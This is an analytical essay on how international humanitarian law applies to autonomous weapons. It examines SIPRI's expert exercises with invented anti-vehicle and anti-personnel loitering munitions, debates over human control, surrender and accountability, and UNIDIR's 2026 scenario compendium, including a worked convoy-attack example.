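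Many participants would accept autonomous weapons in populated areas only with real-time supervision and human intervention. Bruun comments that such a weapon would no longer count as autonomous under SIPRI's definition. But the definition at the start of the report allows an operator to supervise an autonomous weapon and override it. The comment is correct if "intervention" means approving each strike, but not if it means being able to veto one. This distinction could matter in a treaty, because a ban on autonomous weapons in towns might either prohibit a munition whose strikes an operator can veto or leave it unregulated.

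### When the operator cannot step in

Many participants thought that people control a weapon only if they can supervise it and cancel the attack up to the last minute. If people could not do this, some participants would allow an attack only in very narrow circumstances, such as against a large, fixed military installation with no civilians nearby.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that most participants tolerated Alpha-100. A tank is smaller than a military installation and can drive away, and after jamming nobody can cancel the attack. Perhaps most of those who tolerated it were not the ones who insisted on last-minute control, or perhaps some accepted it only with strict limits. Bruun does not explain, and without counts it is impossible to tell how much the two groups overlapped.

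Human Rights Watch (2025) makes the strongest form of the argument for late control. It told the UN group that people should exercise control at the time of attack rather than long before it, because whether civilian harm is excessive depends on surroundings that can change quickly.

The other participants considered constant supervision desirable where the wider operation made it feasible, but not legally required, and thought that users could exercise enough judgement about the situation without it. Ordinary weapons partly support their position. A gun crew cannot recall an artillery shell either, and that does not make artillery unlawful under IHL. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place the crew has chosen, whereas Alpha-100 has two hours to find a target the commander has never seen. Artillery is therefore a much better comparison for a munition that flies for five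 minutes over a small area.

American policy is close to this second position. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (United States, 2018) explains that the Pentagon deliberately chose to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting, and that the machine itself does not have to make legal assessments. The United States (2019) added that autonomous functions could carry out a commander's intentions more accurately and reliably. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (United States, 2020) includes among the uses of autonomy attacks on specific targets that the commander did not know about when activating the weapon, which is how Alpha-100 would operate.

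The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, this means in practice that commanders and operators must still be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. On that reading, the American standard is harder to meet after jamming than the three submissions suggest. But Alpha-100 could meet it over an empty plain if "appropriate" can mean no human intervention at all in some circumstances.

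The ICRC wants designers to ensure that users can monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. It also allows for weapons without this capability, but would require them to have a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. These features would keep a lost munition from searching indefinitely, but it could still strike a tank beside a newly arrived bus during its permitted two hours. The ICRC therefore combines them with the requirement that no civilians be present.

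The UN group has not settled the question. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) finds that the group's approach covers measures such as fixed mission parameters, deactivation mechanisms and a defined area of operation, but not how far the operator should be able to intervene. The United States has also disputed the broader standard of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will, it told the group in 2025 that the term was new and not an IHL requirement.

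### Tracing a strike

If Alpha-100 destroyed a school bus, investigators would want to know who was responsible and why the software misidentified the bus as a tank. Much of the dispute over traceability concerned whether investigators need to explain the software's error to establish who was responsible.

About half the participants would ban the machine-learning version because its mistakes might be impossible to explain. If nobody can explain a mistake, it may be impossible to tell whether the commander used the munition in unsuitable conditions, the developers trained it badly, or everyone acted reasonably and the error was unforeseeable. Each person involved could blame someone else or the software. Austria had argued in the UN talks that those who authorise the use of an autonomous weapon must be able to trace its outcome to human agency.

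The other half answered that IHL does not require an explanation of how the software works internally and that armies can assign responsibility without one. The commander who launched the munition between two villages is responsible for that choice, whatever happened inside the software. If the army has recorded who approved the training data, who tested the system and who set the search area, investigators can examine each decision. Bruun notes that the United States went further in the UN talks, arguing that IHL contains no requirement to trace back at all.

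The second group has the better argument on who was responsible for launching the munition, but investigators cannot tell from records of that decision whether it was reasonable. They also need to know what the commander had been told about the software's weaknesses. Developers can only warn about weaknesses they have found, and extensive tests could reveal many of them even if they did not explain how the model works.

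Both arguments leave out a problem that jamming creates for either kind of software. The munition probably destroys its own recordings on impact, and it cannot send them back beforehand if its link is jammed. Investigators could read every rule in the original Alpha-100 and still not know what its sensors registered in the last seconds. Requiring that this data be recovered or protected might help an investigation more than banning machine learning would.

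Participants agreed that armies must not use an autonomous weapon without procedures for tracing earlier decisions, including those made in programming and testing. Several added that governments answer to their citizens for the use of force, so they need to explain what happened even when nobody has broken the law.

### What users must know

Participants found it easier to agree on what people should know and do than on what to ban. They thought users should understand what triggers a strike and how the error rate changes with conditions. An operator who knows only that Alpha-100 is 85% accurate would greatly overestimate its accuracy in clutter, where it is 65%. Participants also thought developers should test the weapon in simulations as close as possible to the places where an army will use it.

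Users should also have reliable information about how civilians move in the wider area, not just in the search zone. A village market several kilometres away can fill a road that was empty in the morning. This information is hardest to get where Alpha-100 would be most useful, because an enemy that jams the munition's link may also jam the reconnaissance drones. State A could know the area well from earlier flights, but that knowledge would start to go out of date as soon as the jamming began.

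Most participants saw responsibility as collective, extending to the programmers, the people who label training data, the officials who buy the weapon and the staff who plan its use, so each needs a clearly defined role. These duties may have attracted more support partly because they do not prohibit any particular weapon, so a state could accept all of them and still send Alpha-100 over the highway.

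### Several uncertainties at once

Many participants judged features in combination instead of treating any single one as unacceptable. Bruun groups the uncertainties into three kinds: a target that is not military by nature, an environment where civilians may be present, and a system that is unpredictable, for example because it uses machine learning. She reports that most participants found a scenario problematic, if not impermissible, when it had more than one of these.

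| Version | Uncertain target | Uncertain environment | Uncertain system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100 | No | No | No | 0 |
| Variation 1 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Variation 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The pattern follows the same logic as the trade-offs between controls in the 2019 workshop. If civilians might enter the area, for instance, the visible difference between tanks and cars gives them some protection. A second uncertainty, such as software that makes unexplained mistakes, weakens that protection.

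But the Alpha scenarios covered only three of the eight possible combinations of the three yes-or-no facts. None had exactly one uncertainty, so the exercise gives only indirect evidence that a single uncertainty would be acceptable. SIPRI could have tested this by putting the machine-learning version over the unpopulated combat zone, or the rule-based version between the villages. Counting uncertainties also treats them all as equal, although in the invented example above, 90 civilian vehicles seem to matter more than a ten-point difference in accuracy.

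Beta-100, the munition that attacks people, already had two uncertainties in its basic version, although it flew over an unpopulated area. It used deep learning to recognise soldiers, and soldiers can surrender at any moment.

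## The SIPRI exercise of 2024: a munition that attacks people

Beta-100 is smaller and slower than Alpha-100. It carries up to 1.5 kilograms, flies at up to 100 kilometres per hour and can search for 20 minutes. The scenario text in Bruun's annex gives it an area of 15 square kilometres, but a figure in the same report shows 20. State A wants to use it in the mountains to clear trenches from which State B's soldiers launch attacks. State A has seen no civilians there since the war began, but medics and journalists may be present. The enemy can probably jam the radio link, as with Alpha-100.

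The software looks for a military uniform and a visible weapon. Its developers trained it on saws, shovels and video cameras so that it would not mistake them for rifles. They also trained it to detect people holding their arms above their heads, and it does not strike when it does. Its accuracy is 85% in daylight and uncluttered surroundings, and 65% at night. It recognises medical, UN and press emblems 88% of the time.

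The text gives no test result for the surrender gesture, the figure participants needed most. It also describes no way to recognise the wounded, and an unconscious soldier with a rifle across his chest is still in uniform and visibly armed.

### An even split over the trenches

The participants split equally over the trench case. Most of them were specialists in IHL, so the disagreement was not simply between lawyers and campaigners. The 2019 workshop report expected weapons used against people to always need supervision or a person's approval. That conclusion now looks less secure, because half of the 2024 group would have let Beta-100 fly without either.

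Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers a soldier held by the enemy, one who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and one too wounded or sick to defend himself. The protection lapses if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. It extends to anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as out of the fight, but the article does not specify who must recognise this, or when.

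Opponents of Beta-100 argued that the risk of killing soldiers who are surrendering or injured is too high, even in an area that State A can observe and that contains no civilians. They added that nobody could translate surrender or injury into data, because the signs depend heavily on context. Supporters took the risk seriously, but said that the user judges the soldiers' status when activating the weapon, so the weapon does not have to. In their view, existing practice does not require checks up to the moment of impact. They accepted some delay between the user's judgement and impact if the attack's area and duration were very strictly limited.

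An invented flight shows what the delay means for each argument.

| Minute | In the trenches | If someone must check at the strike | If the check at launch is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reconnaissance pictures show armed soldiers, none of them surrendering | The commander's judgement is provisional | The commander makes the judgement that the law requires |
| 6 | A blast knocks one soldier unconscious, with his rifle still strapped to him | The law protects him, but he fits the target profile | The law protects him, but nobody on State A's side can know it |
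| 11 | Another soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands | His life depends on untested gesture software | The software is a useful extra precaution |
| 14 | The munition kills one of the two | State A has killed a protected person without checking | The death is lawful if the commander had good reason to think it unlikely |
| 20 | The flight would have ended | A shorter flight would have reduced the risk but left the soldiers unchecked | A five-minute limit would have prevented this death |

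How quickly the risk grows depends on the fighting. Suppose that in each minute of an assault, 1% of the soldiers still fighting surrender or suffer a disabling wound, and that these soldiers stay where they are. After *t* minutes, the share out of the fight is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. If the munition strikes one soldier at random, that is also the chance that it hits someone it must not attack. Software that spared nine in ten of these people would reduce that chance.

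| Time of the strike | Chance of hitting a protected soldier, no recognition | With software that spares nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 minutes | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 minutes | 18.2% | 2.2% |

A two-minute flight without recognition software carries a 2% risk, about the same as a strike after 20 minutes with it. The supporters' demand for strict time limits therefore makes sense given their own assumptions. But they would still have to say what level of risk is acceptable, and Bruun reports no figure from either side.

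### The torpedo and the trench

Delay alone does not make a weapon unacceptable. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow notes that an American Mk 48 torpedo can run for up to 40 minutes, twice Beta-100's flight time. If the target ship surrendered during the run, he writes, sinking it would be "a tragedy, but not a war crime". He is discussing ethics rather than law, but his example supports the participants who would allow some delay.

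The crew that launches the torpedo, however, has chosen the ship and seen that it is not surrendering. Sparrow describes weapons used this way as on a "tight leash". A weapon on a "long leash" travels or loiters for a long time, or strikes targets that nobody singled out at launch. Beta-100 flies for a shorter time than the torpedo, but it searches an area where State A cannot completely observe the soldiers' movements, so nobody may ever have checked whether a particular soldier is surrendering.

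Sparrow remained undecided about long leashes and raised two doubts. First, if an attacker owes precautions to the particular person who may die, estimating a low overall risk may not count as a reasonable precaution. Second, using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may violate the ban on ordering "no quarter", meaning no survivors. A commander who sends such a weapon may not want to kill people who give up, but leaves them no dependable way to surrender. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether armies must safeguard the opportunity to surrender or merely not deny it on purpose. The ICRC (2026) lists possible violations of the no-quarter rule among the risks of anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

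### What software can recognise

Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, told the UN expert group that distinguishing valid human targets is "immensely more difficult" than identifying tanks or military facilities. Part of the difficulty, according to Sparrow, is that the software has to recognise what a person is doing as well as whether he is a soldier, and the actions that signal surrender vary between countries and types of unit. He concludes that recognising surrender requires recognising an intention.

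*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, rejects that conclusion. Because the law protects those who *clearly* express surrender, the attacker does not have to guess at hidden intentions. Soldiers can lay down their arms and raise their hands, show a white flag or call out, and the article argues that machines can reliably detect such patterns. This is a good answer to the claim that surrender can never be represented as data, but a weaker defence of Beta-100, which recognises only one of those signals. It might still attack a soldier who waves a white cloth with one hand and has his rifle on his back.

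Feigned surrender makes the problem harder. State B's soldiers could raise their hands whenever they heard the munition and pick up their rifles after it passed. Sparrow expects soldiers to do this against any weapon that cannot detect the trick. Some of them might not be cheating, because in Sparrow's view a soldier who surrenders where nobody can take him prisoner may rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. This behavior would give State A a strong incentive to switch off the gesture software.

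There is usually no agreed signal that a soldier is wounded. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that a weapon would have to use camera or infrared images to distinguish people who need protection from soldiers lying in ambush. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) more optimistically rates the problems of recognising protective symbols, basic signs of surrender and "potentially" soldiers out of the fight as "easy to difficult, but not impossible". But its worked example is finding the markings on a field hospital's tents and trucks, which is far easier than judging whether a man lying in a trench can still shoot.

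*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that not everyone has the same legal obligations. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and see that a man has lost his weapon, so he must hold fire. A pilot strafing the same trench does not have to hold fire, because he cannot see this.

That argument would better support the use of Beta-100 if the munition were replacing a pilot. But its mission is to clear trenches, the article's own example of a task in which the attacker sees enough to owe the wounded more care. Its cameras may come close enough to record what an infantryman would see, with nobody watching. If only the commander's knowledge counts, cutting the radio link lowers the standard of care, even though the camera may be recording a man who is plainly helpless. Article 36's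 *Targeting people* (2019) emphasises the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify targets, which instead favours a weapon that keeps someone watching.

### Senior officers in a city

In variation 1, Beta-100 carries a library of faces and searches for well-known senior officers of State B. The officers work in cities, where State A would use the munition instead of precision airstrikes. Bruun gives no separate verdict on this case and mentions it only as one of the scenarios that added civilians. Some participants would make an exception for high-value targets. Bruun does not say whether they had these officers in mind, though senior officers are obvious candidates.

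Facial recognition removes one objection to the trench attack, since the commander knows whom the munition is supposed to kill, but in a crowd it could match the wrong people. If the software wrongly matched only one passer-by in a thousand and scanned 5,000 faces, it would pick out five strangers on average, and at most a few real officers. Even a correct match would show only who the officer is, not whether he is fighting or lying in a hospital bed.

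*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes a comparison that favours such weapons. An army wants to destroy a headquarters where up to ten civilians work. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians whose mops it mistakes for rifles or whose telephone receivers it mistakes for pistols. The article argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the army may even have to choose it.

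Fewer civilians die in that example, but the drone selects each of them as a target. The article treats these deaths as incidental harm in an attack on the headquarters. The ICRC's reasoning about civilian vehicles that trigger a strike would seem to rule out the drone. The example also allows the army only two weapons and one time of attack. The duty of precautions would require the army to consider attacking at night, when the secretaries and cleaners might be at home.

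### Civilians with an "offensive posture"

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. In variation 2, Beta-100 attacks civilians when it calculates that they intend to use force. The software combines weapon detection with "pose estimation", which maps the position of a person's joints, and emotion recognition from faces, gestures and voices. A person who carries a weapon and adopts an "offensive posture" becomes a target.

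All participants rejected this. Most said that deciding whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities depends heavily on context and is difficult in real time even for people. Many also doubted that anyone could translate that judgement into data.

A few participants said they might reconsider if the software relied on actions, such as firing, the surroundings were predictable, and the technology was advanced enough. Almost everyone else would not allow an autonomous weapon to attack civilians under any criteria.

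A person's actions are better evidence that they are taking part in the fighting than their posture. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* recommends holding fire on people without uniforms until they commit violent acts that amount to participation. It acknowledges that a weapon would then miss lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by telephone and people who plant bombs. This restraint would spare civilians whose role is uncertain, but put the army at some disadvantage.

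But even gunfire has to be interpreted in context. Sharkey's goatherd, who was shooting at a wolf, would meet the criterion of actively firing, as would a shopkeeper defending her stock from looters, though neither is taking part in the war. The weapon would have to determine who or what they were shooting at, and why, before they stopped. A fighter who fires once and then drops his rifle may already be protected from attack again by the time the munition arrives.

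The unanimous vote therefore supports only a narrow conclusion, because SIPRI had given the munition an especially weak basis for killing someone and did not ask participants to judge separately a version that selected targets by their actions.

### Objections that do not rest on IHL

Several participants would not use anti-personnel autonomous weapons even if IHL gave no strong reason to prohibit them. Some thought that reducing a person to data points was dehumanising and contrary to human dignity. An ICRC expert similarly said in August 2026 that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

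However, ordinary warfare already treats soldiers as members of a category. An infantryman may shoot a man because of the uniform he wears, knowing nothing else about him, and an artillery crew may know its target only as a set of coordinates. To make a convincing argument from dignity, critics have to identify something that an autonomous weapon takes away and that ordinary warfare does not.

One possibility is that a person decides about *this* man and could choose to spare him. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a machine doesn't take over any decision but "executes processes" for the human who launched it, much as a shell follows its trajectory. That may reassure participants who worried about how much power to give machines, but if the only decision came at launch, nobody decided at minute 14 whether to spare the man in the trench.

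Gunners cannot show mercy to individuals either, so on this version of the argument much of artillery would be wrong too. Its defenders could reply that a shell falls on a place, whereas Beta-100 singles out a man no one has chosen. The difference is real, but participants who rely on it need to explain how far it extends. Most of the group tolerated Alpha-100, which kills a tank's crew by classifying their vehicle. If the wrong lies in classifying people, the objection also applies to software like Lavender, which recommends people for others to strike.

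Rejecting the weapon on these grounds also has a cost if a future Beta-100 would spare surrendering soldiers more often than frightened troops do. Sparrow shows how the required standard depends on one's ethics:

- Those who judge the rules of war by their consequences should accept a machine once it matches what soldiers actually do.
- Those who emphasise duties to individuals should demand at least what a conscientious soldier would do, and might insist on near-perfect recognition.

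People who think killing by machine is degrading in itself would object even to a weapon with a perfect record, so evidence about performance cannot settle that part of the dispute.

A few participants warned about proliferation, escalation and malicious users. The ICRC adds that autonomous weapons can be relatively cheap and easy to build. A ban would not stop an armed group from assembling its own, but it could keep factories from producing them in large numbers and armies from losing or selling them. This argument is weakened because it also applies to cheap anti-vehicle munitions, especially if new software could turn them into munitions that attack people.

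The UN and the Red Cross argue that conflicts may start more easily if the risk seems lower, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Remotely piloted drones may have the same effect, because they also keep an army's own soldiers out of danger. Autonomy adds scale, because an army could launch hundreds of munitions without finding hundreds of pilots.

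The ICRC also fears that police and other security forces would adopt anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Its legal objection here comes from human rights law, which allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The main argument for Beta-100 does not apply to policing, because a uniform and a rifle can make a soldier a lawful target in war, but no comparable category allows police to kill someone on sight.

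Bruun found that participants often used ethical concerns to set limits but rarely explained them in depth, although they were asked to elaborate on the assessment form. She attributes this partly to the method, since both the scenarios and the participants' expertise centred on IHL. This matters for negotiators because "dignity" could support a ban on Beta-100 alone, on every autonomous attack that endangers people, or on targeting software in general, and the participants' brief answers do not show which ban they wanted.

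### Rules built on "human agency"

Despite these disagreements, Bruun found that most, if not all, of the assessments shared the idea that targeting decisions ultimately lie with people. She proposes organising a two-tier treaty around "human agency", meaning the user's ability to reasonably anticipate and control the weapon's behaviour and effects. The first tier would prohibit designs and uses that undermine this ability in all circumstances. The second would set out what users must know and do, and what limits they must observe, to keep this ability.

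The proposal lets negotiators ask who must foresee what, and which fact would make that impossible. These are better questions than whether a weapon is "fully" autonomous. But the proposal does not settle the trench case, because the word "reasonably" allows two readings. Supporters would say the commander can anticipate strikes on armed soldiers within a known area and time, and controls the effects by limiting both. Opponents would say the commander cannot anticipate who will have surrendered by minute 14, and cannot stop the strike.

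The structure somewhat favours the supporters. Beta-100 would probably fall outside the first tier, because a one-minute flight over a trench that State A is watching need not undermine agency. Bruun's definition also leaves out human judgement and intent in the specific attack, which is half of the two-part requirement in the 2020 SIPRI and Red Cross report. A sufficiently predictable munition could therefore satisfy it without anyone considering the individual soldier. Her reasons for preserving agency include ethical concern for those affected, but her definition covers only what the user can foresee and control.

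Bruun also suggests restricting dangerous combinations. Existing rules do this, for example by limiting attacks with air-dropped incendiary weapons on military targets in concentrations of civilians. For Beta-100, states could prohibit attacks on people when no operator can supervise the weapon and call off the strike. This would be narrower than the ICRC's proposed ban on all systems that target people directly, and would fit the 2019 workshop report's conclusion. But supporters of the trench attack would have to give it up, because State A chose Beta-100 for places where remote control is impossible.

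## The UNIDIR scenario compendium of 2026

SIPRI's participants split over the trench partly because they disagreed about how long before a strike a commander may make the legal judgement. Lawyers can disagree about the same question when the weapon is a torpedo. UNIDIR found many such disputes in 2024 and 2025 when it studied how governments and experts apply IHL to autonomous weapons. It then published a catalogue of scenarios that governments can work through themselves.

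### Old disputes about the law

For one part of the study, Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska reviewed the public views of states, scholars and other experts. All of them accepted that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's *The interpretation and application of international humanitarian law* reports that their views are otherwise hard to compare. People who recommended a measure to protect civilians, such as a limit on flight time, often did not specify whether IHL requires it or they were only offering advice.

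UNIDIR also asked officials directly. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (Afina, 2025) describes four regional meetings held in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore between November 2024 and February 2025. Most participants were government experts in law, policy and defence, with a few scholars. *Asia-Pacific Consultation on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a notice from RSIS, the research school that helped to organise the Singapore meeting, reports that officials from 16 countries attended. UNIDIR also consulted selected representatives individually. It held no regional meeting for Eastern Europe, although Russia and Ukraine have more recent experience with loitering munitions than almost any other country.

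In a scenario exercise at each regional meeting, participants worked out which legal duties applied to a fictional use of an autonomous weapon, what practical measures would help to meet those duties, and who could carry out the measures. Diplomats particularly valued hearing from military officers. Across the discussions, participants suggested confining the weapon to a set area, testing it on arrival under local conditions, imposing a temporary curfew to keep civilians away, and withdrawing the weapon from use while investigators examine a suspected violation. Afina found that states were generally more comfortable discussing such measures than trying to agree on what the law means.

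Much of the disagreement about the law had nothing to do with autonomy. Afina cites the question of when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Suppose a civilian drives a truckload of shells towards the front. The truck is a lawful target, but lawyers disagree about the driver, whether a pilot or an autonomous weapon attacks the truck. One may consider him part of the fighting, because guns will soon fire the shells. Another may consider him a civilian with a dangerous job, whose death an attacker must count as civilian harm when judging proportionality.

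In the compendium, Persi Paoli and colleagues write that autonomous weapons amplify such disputes. They do not explain how, but one way is that engineers who write the rules for a munition have to decide the driver's status in advance, and the munition will apply that decision every time. A legal adviser who approves an air strike decides it only for that strike, and a different adviser may decide otherwise the next day.

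Participants disagreed about how far old disputes explain the problem. Some thought autonomous weapons raise new questions, particularly about accountability. Others replied, much as some of SIPRI's participants had, that whoever decides to use the weapon is accountable. The first group tended to want a new treaty, and the second clearer interpretation of existing law. The compendium's summary that "many" differences have older roots is firmer than Afina's account, in which participants were divided on this point. Neither publication gives a count of the disputes.

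Some of the difficulty is also factual. In some regions, herders and farmers carry guns to protect their livestock. A lawyer who knows this will not treat a rifle as strong evidence that someone is a fighter, but software trained on pictures from elsewhere might. More representative training data could reduce that problem without anyone changing their view of the law.

### What the compendium contains

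UNIDIR published the compendium on 15 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)*. Of its 43 scenarios, 29 take place in a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta (not to be confused with SIPRI's munitions of the same names): ten on land, eleven at sea and eight in the air. The other 14 concern Alpha's conflict with an armed group. UNIDIR's table-top exercises of 2020 and 2021 had used four scenarios, all on land and between states. The new scenarios include an enemy command post inside a hydroelectric dam, a submarine near an undersea cable and a sniper in a restless city.

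The scenarios came out of consultations between September 2025 and January 2026. Separate groups for land, sea and air first listed the military operations that might involve force, whether or not anyone expected to use an autonomous weapon in them. The groups then agreed on a template, supplied ideas for scenarios and tested a sample of the drafts, before experts reviewed the whole collection. Persi Paoli and colleagues thank 25 experts by name, including Martin Hagström from the 2019 workshop and Goussac, and two who remain anonymous.

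Users of the compendium start with a military task and ask whether an autonomous weapon would be a suitable way to do it. In SIPRI's exercise, participants instead received a weapon and judged its uses.

Every scenario follows the same template. The table shows how it works for Land-102, an attack on a supply convoy.

| Part of the template | Content in Land-102 |
|---|---|
| Header | War between two states; attack on enemy movement; farmland with villages and canals |
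| Narrative | What has happened up to the moment when the commander is about to use force |
| Mission and targets | Destroy the convoy before it delivers its supplies; attack its escorts, military trucks and one especially valuable truck |
| Ways to use an autonomous weapon | Attack identified military vehicles at a bridge; find the valuable truck; suppress the escorts; watch over the bridge and attack vehicles that try to avoid it |
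| Variables | Seven, including intelligence, civilian traffic, how easy the vehicles are to tell apart, and electronic interference |
| Legal questions | Nearly fifty, on distinction, precautions, proportionality and the choice of weapon |

Each variable has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. For civilian traffic, these are a nearly empty road, civilian vehicles among the convoy, and unpredictable traffic. Seven variables with three versions each allow 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, but users need not explore many of them. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend starting with the basic case and adding complications gradually. Users who change one variable at a time can see which fact changed their answer, which they could not do with SIPRI's variations of Alpha-100.

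By design, the scenarios do not specify the weapon or the force's doctrine, chain of command, rules of engagement or procedures for reviewing weapons. Users supply these details from their own armed forces and label them as additions. An army can then test its real procedures without UNIDIR having to publish or even know them.

The facilitator is responsible only for procedure. This includes keeping the original facts separate from any changes, making sure that lawyers, officers, engineers and diplomats all contribute, and recording where they disagree. The facilitator must not favour an interpretation of the law or steer the group towards a conclusion, and should bring the group back to the scenario if it drifts into general political debate or speculation about technology.

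### An attack on a convoy

In Land-102, Alpha wants to cut off supplies to Beta's defences around a city. A Beta convoy sets out in low light along a narrow road that civilian vehicles also use. It includes two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One commercial vehicle carries specialised munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha does not know which. Alpha's sensors sometimes lose sight of the convoy, and forecasters expect more cloud within the hour. The best place to attack is a canal bridge, because the convoy could disperse into a more populated area after crossing it.

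Alpha's forces may attack only vehicles they have positively identified as military. The most valuable vehicle is on the target list, but they cannot attack it because Alpha does not know which truck it is. To permit the attack, users have to change the intelligence variable to its favourable version, in which Alpha has this information.

Suppose a group of users chooses the attack on identified military vehicles at the bridge. They add four loitering munitions. Each has a camera and a radio link and can search one kilometre of road for ten minutes. The software recognises the convoy's models of armoured vehicle and military truck. The users set civilian traffic to low and assume that the military vehicles are easy to tell apart from civilian ones.

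More than two-thirds of the questions concern distinction, and only one comes under proportionality. The distinction questions cover what the weapon classifies as a target, what data it uses to do so, whether it can recognise medics, wounded soldiers or protected objects, and what it does when it finds them. Other questions concern losing contact with the weapon, documenting how it ranks targets, and whether to attack the convoy or block the road instead.

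Two competent lawyers could answer some of these questions quite differently. One might think a commander's judgement at launch can be enough, and the other that a person must judge each strike.

| Question, in short | Judgement at launch can be enough | A person must judge each strike |
|---|---|---|
| What does the weapon classify as a target? | The convoy's models of armoured vehicle and military truck | The same models, but only as suggestions to an operator |
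| How does the force verify targets when its sensors keep losing the convoy? | Reconnaissance confirms the convoy before launch and the software matches each vehicle | An operator confirms each vehicle on camera |
| What happens if the force loses contact with the weapon? | The munitions search until their ten minutes are up, then disarm | The munitions break off the attack |
| Can the weapon verify that the proportionality assessment still holds just before the strike? | It can check some of the facts, and it holds fire if a car, a bus or someone on foot is within 30 metres | No, so an operator looks at the bridge and judges again |
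| Why choose this weapon? | Its small warhead is less likely than artillery to wreck the bridge | It is suitable only while the radio link works |
| **Type of control** | Mainly limits on the weapon, with an attack timed for low traffic | Mainly supervision and intervention, with limits as a backup |
| **Level of control** | On the loop throughout, and off the loop if the link fails | On the loop for finding vehicles, in the loop for selecting and attacking them |

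Both lawyers can cite the duty to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the strike would be unlawful. The lawyer who relies on the launch decision argues that nothing new becomes apparent after the link fails. The other lawyer replies that an army cannot free itself from the duty by choosing a weapon that leaves it unable to see what has changed.

Many of Afina's participants thought an attack with an autonomous weapon includes its activation, launch and navigation as well as the strike. Both lawyers can accept that view and still disagree about what anyone must check between launch and impact.

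The answers in the right-hand column also mean that the army would not be using an autonomous weapon under the UN group's draft definition, because a person intervenes in selecting every target. The lawyer has in effect said that the army should use a remotely controlled weapon in the convoy case.

The commercial truck drivers revive the older dispute over who is taking a direct part in hostilities. If the strikes would probably kill three drivers, a lawyer who thinks they are taking a direct part counts no civilian deaths, while one who disagrees counts three. Either view is compatible with either column of the table. But the rule for holding fire in the middle column covers cars, buses and people on foot, not trucks. Whoever wrote it has decided that the drivers do not count as civilians, or that their deaths would not be excessive. The munitions would apply the same decision to a farmer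 driving his own truck over the bridge.

None of the questions supplied for the convoy scenario is directly about whether a person must make any of these checks. Most begin from what the weapon can do. A group that used only these questions could describe the software in detail and never discuss the point on which the two lawyers differ. The user guide makes this less likely by telling every group to consider what human judgement and control the situation requires. Land-101, a scenario about an attack on apartment buildings, does include a question on whether IHL requires a human to take steps to reduce civilian harm, and on what legal basis.

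### When the trucks look like ordinary freight

If the users switch only the vehicle recognition variable to its adverse version, the military cargo trucks resemble commercial freight trucks.

The lawyer who relied on the launch decision has to remove the trucks from the target profile, which leaves the two armoured vehicles. Destroying them would help ground troops stop the convoy, but if no troops are nearby, the supplies will probably get through and the expected military advantage is much smaller. A risk to civilians that was acceptable for destroying the convoy's military vehicles may be excessive for destroying two escorts. The change in how the trucks look has therefore altered the proportionality assessment as well as the list of targets.

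The lawyer who wanted a person to judge each strike still does. But an operator looking at a dark picture of two similar trucks may be no better than the software at telling them apart. The operator would need another source of information, such as a reconnaissance drone that has followed the military trucks since they left their depot.

If such a drone can reliably relay the trucks' positions, the other lawyer could also put them back on the target list. Both lawyers now want the same practical measure but still disagree about the law, much as Afina found in the regional meetings. The target list, the expected effect of the attack and the information the force needs first have changed, but the levels of control in the table have not.

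The presence of civilian vehicles in the convoy could also change the level of human control required. The lawyer who relied on the launch decision might no longer let the munitions continue after losing contact. The two lawyers' answers would then be closer, because both would require a working link, although one would accept a veto and the other would insist on approval.

Users can also work backwards from the attack to the weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest starting with the intended effect and the legal requirements, then deriving what the system must be able to do. Some invented numbers show how this might work for the convoy. The software recognises 90% of the four military vehicles, or 3.6 on average, and there are six civilian vehicles near the bridge. The planners will accept at most one wrong identification in twenty. If the software mistakes a share *f* of the civilian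 vehicles for targets, the share of its identifications that are wrong is

6*f* / (6*f* + 3.6)

This stays below 5% only if *f* is below about 3.2%. With twelve civilian vehicles near the bridge, the limit falls to about 1.6%. The engineers therefore need to estimate the traffic before they can say how accurate the software must be, since a munition that is accurate enough for light traffic at midnight may not be for heavier traffic on a market day.

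### Why it gives no answers

Persi Paoli and colleagues leave all legal conclusions to the compendium's users. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, whose member states disagree about what IHL requires. To give a model answer to Land-102, Persi Paoli and colleagues would have had to side with one of the two lawyers, and governments that preferred the other's view would have had little reason to use the compendium.

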